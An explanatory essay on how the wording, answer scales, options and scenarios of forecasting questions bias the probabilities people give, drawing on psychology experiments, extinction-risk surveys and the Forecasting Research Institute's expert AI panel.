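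There is little evidence on how forecasters respond to who is asking. The Manifold study is the most relevant, because in its personal questions the asker is also the person whose behaviour decides the answer. Readers can infer that the asker has a goal and probably means to reach it. This cue is valid but weak, since the shares in the table imply that the odds of Yes were only about 1.13 times as high for personal questions as for outside events. The odds implied by average final prices were about 1.3 times as high, so traders gave the cue too much weight.

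The error was larger where the outcome was still in doubt. Among questions with a final price between 20% and 80%, the price was 9.4 points too high on average for personal questions, compared with 1.2 points for questions about outside events. The askers' own trading did not cause this, since a week before closing, personal questions on which the asker never traded were still 7.6 points more overpriced than comparable questions about outside events.

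Chen and colleagues consider two explanations. Traders may want the asker to succeed, or they may know little beyond the stated goal and give it too much weight. They did not overprice unwanted outcomes, which fits both explanations, because an outcome such as illness isn't a stated goal. Traders who had dealt with the asker before did no better than strangers at picking the winning side. The study can't isolate the effect of the asker's identity, because a question about the asker's thesis differs from one about an election in much more than who wrote it. A cleaner test would give random groups the same question under different sponsors' names.

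### The crowd's forecast as a cue

Many platforms show forecasters what others think before asking for an answer, and this is usually the most informative cue on the page. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in the 2024 US presidential race, every forecast based on market prices was more accurate than every model based on polls. The exception was individual House districts, where Kalshi's markets ran for only six days.

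A displayed price doesn't show where its information came from. In February 2026 Kalshi asked whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. The price of Yes fell from roughly 70 cents to 30 after his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and other members traded on the news. Bezos did not attend, as the lower price had suggested. A similar question about the actor Mark Wahlberg opened at about 77 cents and stayed near that level until the day of the game, when traders realised he wasn't coming. Anyone who relied on the price before then would have been badly misled.

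The cost of the cue falls mainly on the group. Suppose each of 100 forecasters makes a private estimate that is typically off by 20 percentage points, with errors that are independent and cancel out on average. The site displays a forecast that is typically off by 10 points, for unrelated reasons. Each forecaster answers halfway between the private estimate and the displayed one. In the units of the Brier score, the expected penalty for error is:

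- for one forecaster, 0.20² = 0.04 without the display, and (0.20² + 0.10²)/4 = 0.0125 with it;
- for the average of all 100, 0.20²/100 = 0.0004 without the display, and 0.10²/4 + 0.20²/400 = 0.0026 with it.

Every individual does better, but the group's average does more than six times worse. Averaging the answers cancels private errors, but every answer also contains half of the displayed forecast's error, which averaging can't remove. Real forecasters read the same news, so their private errors already overlap, and seeing the same forecast reduces their independence less. Even so, 100 answers given after seeing the same number provide less evidence than 100 independent answers.

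An error in a displayed price can persist. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Manifold in which researchers placed random trades. The trades moved prices for weeks, and the effect was larger where fewer people were trading. Later traders may have taken the altered price as evidence, or too few may have cared enough to correct it. Either way, a forecaster who arrived in the meantime saw a price that looked like the crowd's opinion but was partly the result of chance.

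## Answer scales, options, dates and units

The space for answering a forecasting question usually contains numbers, such as ranges to tick or the ends of a slider, and may have a unit printed after the blank. In 1985 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues tested how much such numbers influence people's answers. They asked 132 German adults how much television they watched each day and gave everyone six ranges to choose from. The ranges ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours" for about half of them, and from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half" for the others.

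With the low ranges, 16% of people reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% with the high ranges.

Few people keep track of how much television they watch. Schwarz proposed that they assume the researcher has built the scale around normal habits, so the middle ranges describe the average viewer and the ends describe unusual ones. A man who thinks he watches slightly more than most people then ticks the range just above the middle, which is one and a half to two hours on the low scale and three and a half to four on the high one. As this explanation predicts, respondents who saw the high ranges also thought that other people watched more.

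Forecasting questions often use ranges like these. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, reproduces a question about how many Russian rubles a US dollar would buy on 31 May 2024. The options were less than 80, three ranges of five rubles each between 80 and 95, and 95 or more. Someone who knows nothing about the ruble can infer that the question writer expected a rate near 87. That cue is valid if the writer looked up the current rate before choosing the ranges, but a forecaster who has also looked it up learns almost nothing more from them. In Schwarz's experiment the cue was uninformative because the researchers assigned the two scales without regard to how much anyone watched.

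### How the number of options changes a probability

Many questions ask for a probability for every option, and then it matters how many options there are. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed in 2005 that people begin by dividing the probability equally among the options in front of them. They then adjust toward what they believe, but not far enough. The result is partition dependence, the tendency of a judged probability to depend on how many options the range is cut into. Clemen's later work with Canan Ulu on continuous quantities supports a simple weighted average:

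reported probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × (options covering the event / all options)

The weight *w* measures how far a forecaster's report shifts from their own belief toward an equal split across the options, from 0 (no shift) to 1 (the equal split itself). Suppose a forecaster with *w* = 0.3 believes an event has a 10% chance. If the options are Yes and No, they report 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%. If the event is one of five options, they report 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%, or 13%.

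The asker can also raise the answer by splitting the event into several options. Suppose the question is when people will first land on Mars, and the same forecaster thinks a landing before 2050 has a 10% chance. If the options are "before 2035", three five-year periods up to 2049, and "2050 or later, or never", four of the five fall before 2050, and the forecaster's answers for those four add up to 31%. With one option for everything before 2050 and four for the time after it, the answer for a landing before 2050 would be 13%. By the same rule, offering three scenarios for the future of AI pulls the probability given to each toward a third.

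An analyst can detect the pull toward equal shares by giving random halves of a panel different sets of options. If one half answers 22% with two options and the other answers 13% with five, the gap of 9 points must equal *w* × (50% − 20%), where *w* is the weight on equal shares. That gives *w* = 0.3, and removing the pull from either answer gives a belief of 10%. Checking that the answers total 100% won't detect the pull, because the beliefs and the equal shares each total 100%, and so does any mixture of the two.

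The weighted average can't be right for very unlikely events. With *w* = 0.3 nobody could ever answer a Yes/No question with less than 15%, and people plainly do. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich had earlier proposed a version that works on odds instead:

reported odds = (options covering the event / other options)^*w* × (believed odds)^(1 − *w*)

For a belief of 10% it gives similar answers, 18% with two options and 12% with five. For a belief of one in a million, a Yes/No question produces a report of about 1 in 16,000, which is far below 15% but still about 60 times the belief. Under either version, the pull toward an equal split inflates the smallest beliefs by the largest factor.

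Fox and Rottenstreich also showed that a question can suggest options without listing any. They asked some people for the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and others for the chance that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. Both wordings describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Answers were closer to one half with the first wording and closer to one in seven with the second.

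Some of this could be the kind of inference Schwarz described, since an asker who lists four periods before 2050 seems to take an early landing seriously. But Fox and Clemen concluded that guesses about what the researcher had in mind could not explain all of it. They also found that the bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but that experts in probability still showed it, including leading decision analysts, who write such options for other people as part of their job.

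### Inflation surveys with and without bins

Several central banks ask households how likely inflation over the next twelve months is to fall into each of several ranges, called bins. *Framing Effects in Consumer Expectations Surveys* (Pavlova, 2024) reports an experiment that the German central bank included in its household survey in September 2020. The experiment randomly assigned about 4,000 people to four groups. Two groups saw the usual bins, which are centred on zero and run from below −12% to above 12%. The other two instead gave the lowest, highest and most likely rates they expected. Within each pair, one group answered about "the inflation rate" and the other about "prices in general".

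| Average expected change over 12 months | With bins | Without bins |
|---|---|---|
| "The inflation rate" | 2.09% | 4.31% |
| "Prices in general" | 3.50% | 5.51% |

Removing the bins raised expected inflation by about two percentage points under either wording. The lowest rate people considered possible rose even more. For the wording "the inflation rate", it averaged −3.31% with bins and 2.20% without. People who saw the bins, half of which covered falling prices, gave falling prices some probability, while those who had to supply their own numbers mostly didn't mention falling prices.

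Partition dependence predicts this result. Probability spread equally over symmetrical bins has an average of zero, so any pull toward the equal split lowers the answer. If the bins caused the whole difference, the formula would give a *w* of 0.52 for "the inflation rate" and 0.36 for "prices in general". Those figures are probably too high, because the bins were not the only change. Pavlova had to compute an average from three numbers in one format and from a set of probabilities in the other. Twice as many people left the inflation question blank when it had no bins (13.4% against 6.7%), so the groups are not quite alike. The estimated effect on "the inflation rate" ranges from 1.1 to 2.5 points across Pavlova's three statistical models. The effect was about two points smaller among people with a college education, which fits Fox and Clemen's finding about knowledge.

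Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) provide cleaner evidence because their experiment kept the format the same and changed only the bins. They shifted the bins up or down, or made them narrower or wider, and the forecasts changed to match, in some cases by several percentage points.

Neither result shows which format is more accurate. German consumer prices rose by about 4% in the year after Pavlova's survey, much closer to the answers given without bins, but that was a single year, and the recovery from the pandemic made it unusual.

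### Anchors and slider bounds

A number can pull people's estimates toward it even when they know it carries no information. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Psychologists call this anchoring. Unlike Schwarz's effect, it isn't explained by inference about the asker, because nobody could reasonably think the wheel's number had anything to do with Africa.

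If any number on the page can act as an anchor, askers have a great deal to worry about. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, tested several candidates together. They asked people to predict the results of three development economics studies that a journal had provisionally accepted before the results were known. They randomly varied four things:

- whether the reference values shown to forecasters were small or large;
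- whether forecasters answered in the study's own units or in standard deviations;
- whether they typed a number or moved a slider;
- whether the slider's bounds were narrow or wide.

Most of this made little difference. Large reference values did not reliably produce large forecasts, contrary to what simple anchoring would predict. The exception was slider width, as wider bounds went with higher forecasts.

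DellaVigna and colleagues found that a longer slider raised forecasts throughout the distribution. If the shorter slider had lowered forecasts just by cutting off the highest ones, only the top of the distribution would have moved. The result suggests that people were partly choosing a position on the line, much as the television viewers did when they ticked just above the middle. For example, a forecaster who expects a modest benefit might put the marker a quarter of the way from zero to the top. That means 0.1 standard deviations on a slider that ends at 0.4, and 0.25 on one that ends at 1.0.

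This may also be why the reference values mattered less. A forecaster can ignore an example but has to use the slider to answer. Three studies in one field are not enough to establish this as a rule, but they suggest that a question writer with limited time should check the ends of the scale before other numbers on the page.

### Asking for amounts instead of probabilities

Question writers can avoid suggesting ranges by fixing the probabilities and letting the forecaster supply the amounts. In this quantile format, a forecaster answering the ruble question gives the exchange rate that the actual rate has a 5% chance of falling at or below, then does the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. The page shows no exchange rates, so the forecaster can't infer from it what the asker thinks is normal.

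Zhu and colleagues ran a series of surveys with 1,147 people recruited online to find out which format better identifies good forecasters. Participants answered two sets of six questions in an early survey, then answered the same sets in a late survey with the formats swapped. They answered three other sets in between.

| Measure | Probabilities for fixed ranges | Amounts for fixed probabilities |
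|---|---|---|
| Consistency across six questions in the early survey (1 is perfect) | 0.06 to 0.50 | 0.54 to 0.71 |
| Correlation between accuracy in the early and late surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of differences in accuracy predictable from the surveys in between | 17% | 66% |

Part of the reason is that ranges hide differences between forecasters. When the outcome falls near the middle, where most people expected it, sensible forecasters have all put their probability in the same few ranges and get similar scores. When it falls in the end range, a poor forecaster who put everything there can get a perfect score by luck. On the ruble question, forecasters who were sure of a rate of 96 and those who were sure of 200 would have given the same answer, 100% for "95 or more".

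Some people don't understand the quantile format. Participants entered amounts that fell as the percentages rose, or that rose and then fell again as if they were drawing a bell curve. Such answers are impossible, because a rate with a 75% chance of not being exceeded can't be lower than one with a 25% chance.

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, give a reason to keep ranges in some cases. They controlled the numbers each person saw, so every question about those numbers had a known right answer. People were more accurate when they drew the whole distribution in a graphical interface than when they answered direct questions about points on it. The two studies measure different things, since Goldstein and Rothschild's participants described numbers they had already seen rather than predicting anything. A drawing interface also needs endpoints,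 so it has the same problem as the slider.

Neither comparison establishes whether ranges or amounts produce higher forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) gives direct evidence that the choice of format matters for dates. AI researchers gave inconsistent answers when asked for the chance of an event by a given year and for the year when that chance would reach a given level.

Offering fewer options isn't a remedy either. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to coarser scales, including ones that match phrases such as "likely". Co-author Barbara Mellers summarised the result in an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, saying that scales with too few categories reduce accuracy and that the best forecasters lose the most. The loss was especially large for very rare events. Someone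 who thinks an event has a one in a thousand chance can't express that on a scale whose lowest step is "0 to 10%".

### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

The largest recorded effect of an answer format concerns a very rare event, human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Bridget Williams and the institute count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%.

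The institute also put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, recruited through an online platform. They answered in percent. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, also between those of the superforecasters (0.38%) and the experts (3%).

The researchers then gave the same people a different form. It began with ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the blank in "1 in X" for each risk.

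| Median answer from the public | In percent | As "1 in X", after the examples | Percent answer is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction corresponds to an expected 400 million deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance to about 530. A government weighing the cost of precautions against these figures would reach opposite conclusions depending on which form its advisers had used.

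At least three things changed between the forms. The unit went from percent to odds, the examples appeared, and people were answering for a second time. Any of these could have lowered the answers.

The unit matters if people have a feeling for which numbers are small. In percent, 1% is the smallest whole number, and everyday percentages mostly describe things like elections and rain. Odds of one in a million bring lotteries to mind. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives an example in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had told journalists that she was an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction, but when pressed for a number, she said about 15%. An earlier survey of Americans shows how little basis such percentages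 have. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, over seven times the 2% in the institute's survey, although the most common answer was about 1%.

The examples may have worked as anchors, or hinted that extinction is about as unlikely as a lightning strike. They may also have helped respondents understand small probabilities. Karger suspects that many respondents don't distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000 until they see examples of events with such probabilities. If so, the later answers are better informed than the earlier ones.

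Being asked a question again is a cue. By Grice's reasoning, someone who repeats the question and adds a list of rare events seems to be hinting that the earlier answer was too high. The institute asked the same people twice, and could have avoided this problem by giving each version to a random half of them.

When the researchers removed the rarest example from the list in another round, several respondents gave extinction the lowest probability that remained. They seem to have been picking the bottom of the scale more than estimating the risk. Karger says that they could be badly miscalibrated or could be trying to tell the researchers that the risk is very low, and that he isn't sure how to tell which.

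On the second reading, respondents have a stable opinion that extinction is very unlikely, and the answer format determines what number they give for it. The medians lend this some support, since AI extinction risk was two fifths of total extinction risk on the percent form and half of it on the odds form. The public's view of how the two risks compare hardly changed, while the estimates themselves fell by a factor of more than half a million. Readers of such surveys can therefore trust the comparison between risks more than the size of either.

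Commenters on the institute's announcement proposed a way to separate the effect of the unit from that of the examples. One group would answer in percent after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% chance of death by lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five. The odds group should give lower answers if the unit matters more, and the percent group should if the examples matter more.

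### Whether experts would move as far

A Forecasting Research Institute employee, replying to those comments in a personal capacity, expected the tournament's participants to be less affected because most of the experts already had a view about these risks, making them less likely to take one from the form, and superforecasters are more used to handling probabilities than the public is. The tournament's results offer some support for this. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million, for human extinction from AI by 2030, so answering in percent did not stop them from using very small numbers.

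The commenter who had raised the problem agreed with the prediction but thought it settled little. The public's answers had changed by a factor of almost a million, so experts could be far less affected and still change their answers enormously. The commenter imagined superforecasters' answers dropping by a factor of a thousand and experts' by a factor of ten thousand. The superforecasters' 1% would then become 1 in 100,000, and the experts' 6% would become about 1 in 170,000. The experts would no longer be the more worried group, and the tournament's best-known finding would have depended on asking for answers as percentages.

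Fox and Clemen found that knowledge weakens the pull of a scale but does not remove it, which favours a middle position. The tournament's later results are only indirect evidence. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's short-run questions and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and much better than the educated public. This makes it more likely that both groups handle numbers more carefully than the public does. But those questions were about developments over a few years, and skill at them may not extend to telling a chance of one in a hundred from one in a million.

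The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores practically zero. A forecaster could overstate remote risks ten-thousandfold on every question and lose almost nothing in the rankings. Superforecasters earned their title under this kind of scoring, so the title is weak evidence that their smallest probabilities are right.

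The direct test would be to give experts and superforecasters the odds form. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet done this, and no such test appears to have been published since. He described a related experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on events whose frequency is known. People estimate, for example, the chance that an American will die of a bee or wasp sting, and the researchers compare the answers from each question format with mortality records. Early data from a few hundred people indicated that some formats produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger cautioned that this might not hold up.

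Such an experiment can show which form gets the most accurate answers about deaths from stings. Using the same form for extinction assumes that people misjudge both kinds of event in the same way. They may not, because deaths from stings are recorded every year, whereas forecasters of human extinction can rely only on arguments.

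## Detailed descriptions and scenarios

Arguments about unprecedented events often take the form of a story. A forecaster who reads a step-by-step account of how a war could begin may then think the war is more likely. That is reasonable if the story contains new information. But readers could have imagined much of the detail themselves, and each added detail is another thing that has to happen for the story to come true.

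### The conjunction rule

For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

Here P(B | A) is the probability of B if A happens. It can't exceed 1, so adding B to a description can lower the description's probability but never raise it.

Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that professional forecasters gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone, although the combination cannot be more likely. In July 1982, seven months after Poland's government imposed martial law, the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric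 means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

The longer description should have received the lower probability, because the two powers could also have broken off relations over something other than Poland. Instead, it received more than three times the probability of the shorter one. The invasion supplied a cause, which made a break in relations easier to believe.

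The two groups saw different questions, so some of the gap could come from people inferring that the asker had a reason to expect an invasion. That inference can't explain the error when the same person sees both descriptions. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most of them, 85%, judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer defensible.

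The same paper found that people make this mistake less often when they estimate counts instead of percentages. When asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. When asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. Counting makes it easier to see that everyone in the second group is also in the first.

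### Unpacking an event and imagining it

The Istanbul answers were inconsistent, but that doesn't establish which was worse. Perhaps the forecasters who considered the suspension alone forgot about Poland and answered too low. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account around this possibility in 1994, which they called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves:

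judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The quantity *s* is support, meaning how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Splitting a description into parts usually increases its total support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make each possibility more vivid.

Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole put them at 58% of deaths on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, giving averages of 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%. Splitting unnatural causes in the same way raised their total from 32% to 53%. A tendency to give listed options equal shares could explain some of these increases.

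Doctors also judge a group of possibilities more likely when more of them are named. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues gave physicians a case of abdominal pain and asked for the probability of each diagnosis on a list. When the list had two named diagnoses and "none of the above", the last option received 50% on average. When the list also named three diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered, those three and the new "none of the above" received 69% in total.

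A forecasting question can name specific causes of an event without asking for a separate estimate for each. Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people in 1993 how much they would pay for life insurance on a flight. The average was $14.12 for cover against terrorism and $12.03 for cover against death for any reason, although the second policy also covers terrorism. Similarly, "Will the government fall this year, whether through a lost vote, a split in the coalition or a resignation?" could draw a higher answer than "Will the government fall this year?"

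Picturing an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. In a 1982 field study by Larry Gregory and colleagues, 47% of householders who had imagined using cable television later subscribed, compared with 20% of those who had only heard about its benefits. The gap shows that imagining can have a strong effect, but subscribing was the householders' own decision, and a forecaster has no such control over an election.

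In a 1991 review of such studies, Koehler proposed that people who explain or imagine an outcome temporarily treat it as true. They notice evidence that fits, interpret ambiguous facts in its favour, and find it hard to set the assumption aside afterwards. Having them imagine a different outcome as well should therefore help. Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students given vague symptoms that were hard to picture thought they were less likely to catch it than students who hadn't tried to picture it.

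In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock described scenario exercises he ran with political experts. The experts worked through several ways in which, for example, Canada could hold together or break up. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to a complete set of mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The exercises most affected the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were otherwise the better forecasters. They could see how each scenario might come true, and gave too much probability to too many of them.

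### When a scenario improves a forecast

Planners use scenarios because people tend to be too sure of one future. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell wrote scenarios in which oil-producing countries forced prices up, so its managers had considered that possibility before the 1973 crisis. People underestimate the chance of an event when they have never thought of how it could happen, and a scenario can correct this.

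Experiments support the idea too. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1980 that people's confidence matched their accuracy better after they wrote down reasons their chosen answer might be wrong. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that people who constructed scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps because most people's ranges are too narrow.

These results are compatible with Tetlock's. A wider range for next year's oil price is usually an improvement. But when a forecaster assigns probabilities to separate outcomes, raising one means lowering another, and scenario exercises encourage people to raise them all. If three futures that cover every possibility receive 60%, 50% and 40%, the total is 50 points too high, and the exercise doesn't show which estimates to lower. A single scenario is riskier still, because it doesn't prompt the reader to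 imagine the alternative.

### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction tournament, began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which drew on 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. One question in the first round presented three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. The scenarios filled more than two pages, and the table gives a small part of them.

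| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely novel solutions to hard problems | Rapid advances that improve on existing technology | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
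| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

An ability counted only if an AI system could do the task about as reliably as a professional and for no more than a professional's pay. Panelists forecast which of three scenarios the panel would choose in December 2030 as "best matching" the state of AI. Their probabilities had to total 100%, and there was no option for "none of these".

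Within days, Bouchard (2025) argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. If the slow scenario includes robots that load dishwashers, panelists may assume at least that much progress and adjust upward from it. Bouchard would have preferred a slow scenario in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly.

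The television scale raised the same concern, because people took its middle ranges to describe the average viewer. The LEAP question encouraged that reading by calling its moderate scenario "middle-of-the-road".

Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's lead author, replied that "best matching" covers outcomes outside the three descriptions. If AI stalled completely, the slow scenario would still be the closest, so a panelist who expected a stall could assign it 100% probability. Murphy added that the panelists were sophisticated enough to understand this, that more scenarios would make a long survey longer, and that other LEAP questions covered the extremes. Some panelists had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

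Murphy answered the complaint that some futures fit none of the form's options, but not the concern about anchoring. A panelist can know that "slow" includes stagnation and still be influenced by a page that presents considerable progress as the minimum. Benjamin Tereick, a grantmaker who had recommended funding the institute, argued that a large framing effect should produce a mismatch between answers to this question and answers to the survey's other questions, and he doubted there was one. Bouchard correctly replied that nobody can measure the effect of a wording from one version of a question. Murphy said LEAP was running its own framing tests and would share the results.

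Asking for the "best matching" scenario also changes what the number means. Each scenario is a long conjunction, so the probability that all of it comes true can't exceed that of its least likely part. In a later comment, Bouchard put the chance that AI would have the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. Someone could agree with that estimate and still answer 90% for "slow" if they expected little progress and "slow" was the nearest option. Similarly, AI that did the work of every programmer but couldn't fix a tap might best match "rapid" without fulfilling it.

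The institute's early summaries left out this distinction. Its announcement gave a 23% chance of a rapid scenario in which AI writes prizewinning novels, outcompetes every software engineer and develops cancer cures. Anyone who read that as the probability of all those things happening together would have overestimated how likely the experts thought that was. Murphy agreed that the "best matching" qualifier belonged in the results.

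### How the slow scenario looks in late 2026

AI has since passed parts of the slow scenario four years ahead of its date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a human professional would need for the software tasks that models can complete. In August 2025 the best figure was 2 hours 17 minutes with success in half of attempts, well short of eight hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 at a much stricter 80% success rate. By late 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

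The robot part of the scenario is more doubtful. Bouchard pointed out that in late 2025, Metaculus's median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. The slow scenario requires less than that, since its robots are slow and need occasional help, but they must be affordable and dependable.

On software, the scenario that Bouchard considered far too ambitious to be the lowest one turned out to be too modest. The panelists who thought AI had already reached it in 2025 were closer, though METR's figures suggest their date was too early. This doesn't show that the question was neutral, because an anchor can pull answers toward the truth. The panelists might have given different numbers if the lowest scenario had been stagnation.

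The missing option also made the answers ambiguous. On average, experts put 28% on "slow", a scenario the LEAP report described as progress levelling off near current capabilities. Some experts may have meant that, while others may have meant the substantial gains written in the scenario itself. The data don't show how much of the 28% came from each group.

### A share of panelists is not a probability

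A second problem concerned what panelists had to predict. The LEAP report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030. titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, separated three questions that the report had run together:

- How likely is rapid progress?
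- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if not. Her answer to the second question should be:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

The extra 13 points come from her doubts about the panel, not from greater optimism about AI. Even if she thought the panel was only 10% likely to be wrong in either direction, her answer would be 28%.

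The best answer to the third question also depends on the scoring. Suppose she expects about 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. If the institute squares the distance between her forecast and the actual share, as titotal reports it does, she should give the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities, again about 36%. If it used the distance without squaring it, she should answer 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

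Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull has erupted since 2025. The true answer will be close to either 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might sensibly answer 100%. But under squared scoring their best answer is 51%, even though nobody expects the true share to be that.

Running the calculation backward shows how little the published figure reveals. Suppose an expert understood the question, answered it to get the best squared score, and wrote 23%. Her belief in rapid progress depends on how far she trusts the panel:

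| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Belief that would produce an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

Many panelists probably didn't do this. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and the instructions also told panelists to select the scenario that "best represents your views", which is yet another task. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question. Anyone who simply wrote down a probability of rapid progress would have given the number the LEAP report claimed to report. Since nobody knows how many did so, the 23% has no single interpretation.

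The institute corrected the text by early December 2025. The LEAP report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario, and the institute made the same change to its announcement. The description is now accurate, but the correction can't show how the panelists understood the question when they answered it.

Ezra Karger defended the design. Experts may still disagree in 2030 about whether "rapid progress" came true, so he argued for forecasting the panel's verdict, which can be scored. The format also separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from their forecast of what colleagues will say. titotal agreed that forecasts need to be scored but replied that one number can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. An expert who answers 50% might think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will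 be unanimous, or might think the panel will answer at random. titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and adding a question that can be scored.

Karger also objected that the error affected one of 18 questions and none of the LEAP report's five main findings, and titotal largely agreed. But that question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know, and the one they were most likely to quote.

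*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing and anchoring among the limits of expert surveys and suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may separate real changes of mind from noise. Repetition can't remove a bias that the wording introduces every time, but if the bias stays about the same, it largely cancels out when an analyst compares one round with the next. For example, LEAP twice asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The change between rounds is better evidence than the average from either round. Among people who answered both times, the average rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

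### AI 2027 as a forecast and as a story

*AI 2027*, the most widely read scenario about AI, has a date in its title. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In it, a fictional company's AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027, speeds up AI research and leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) around the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone.

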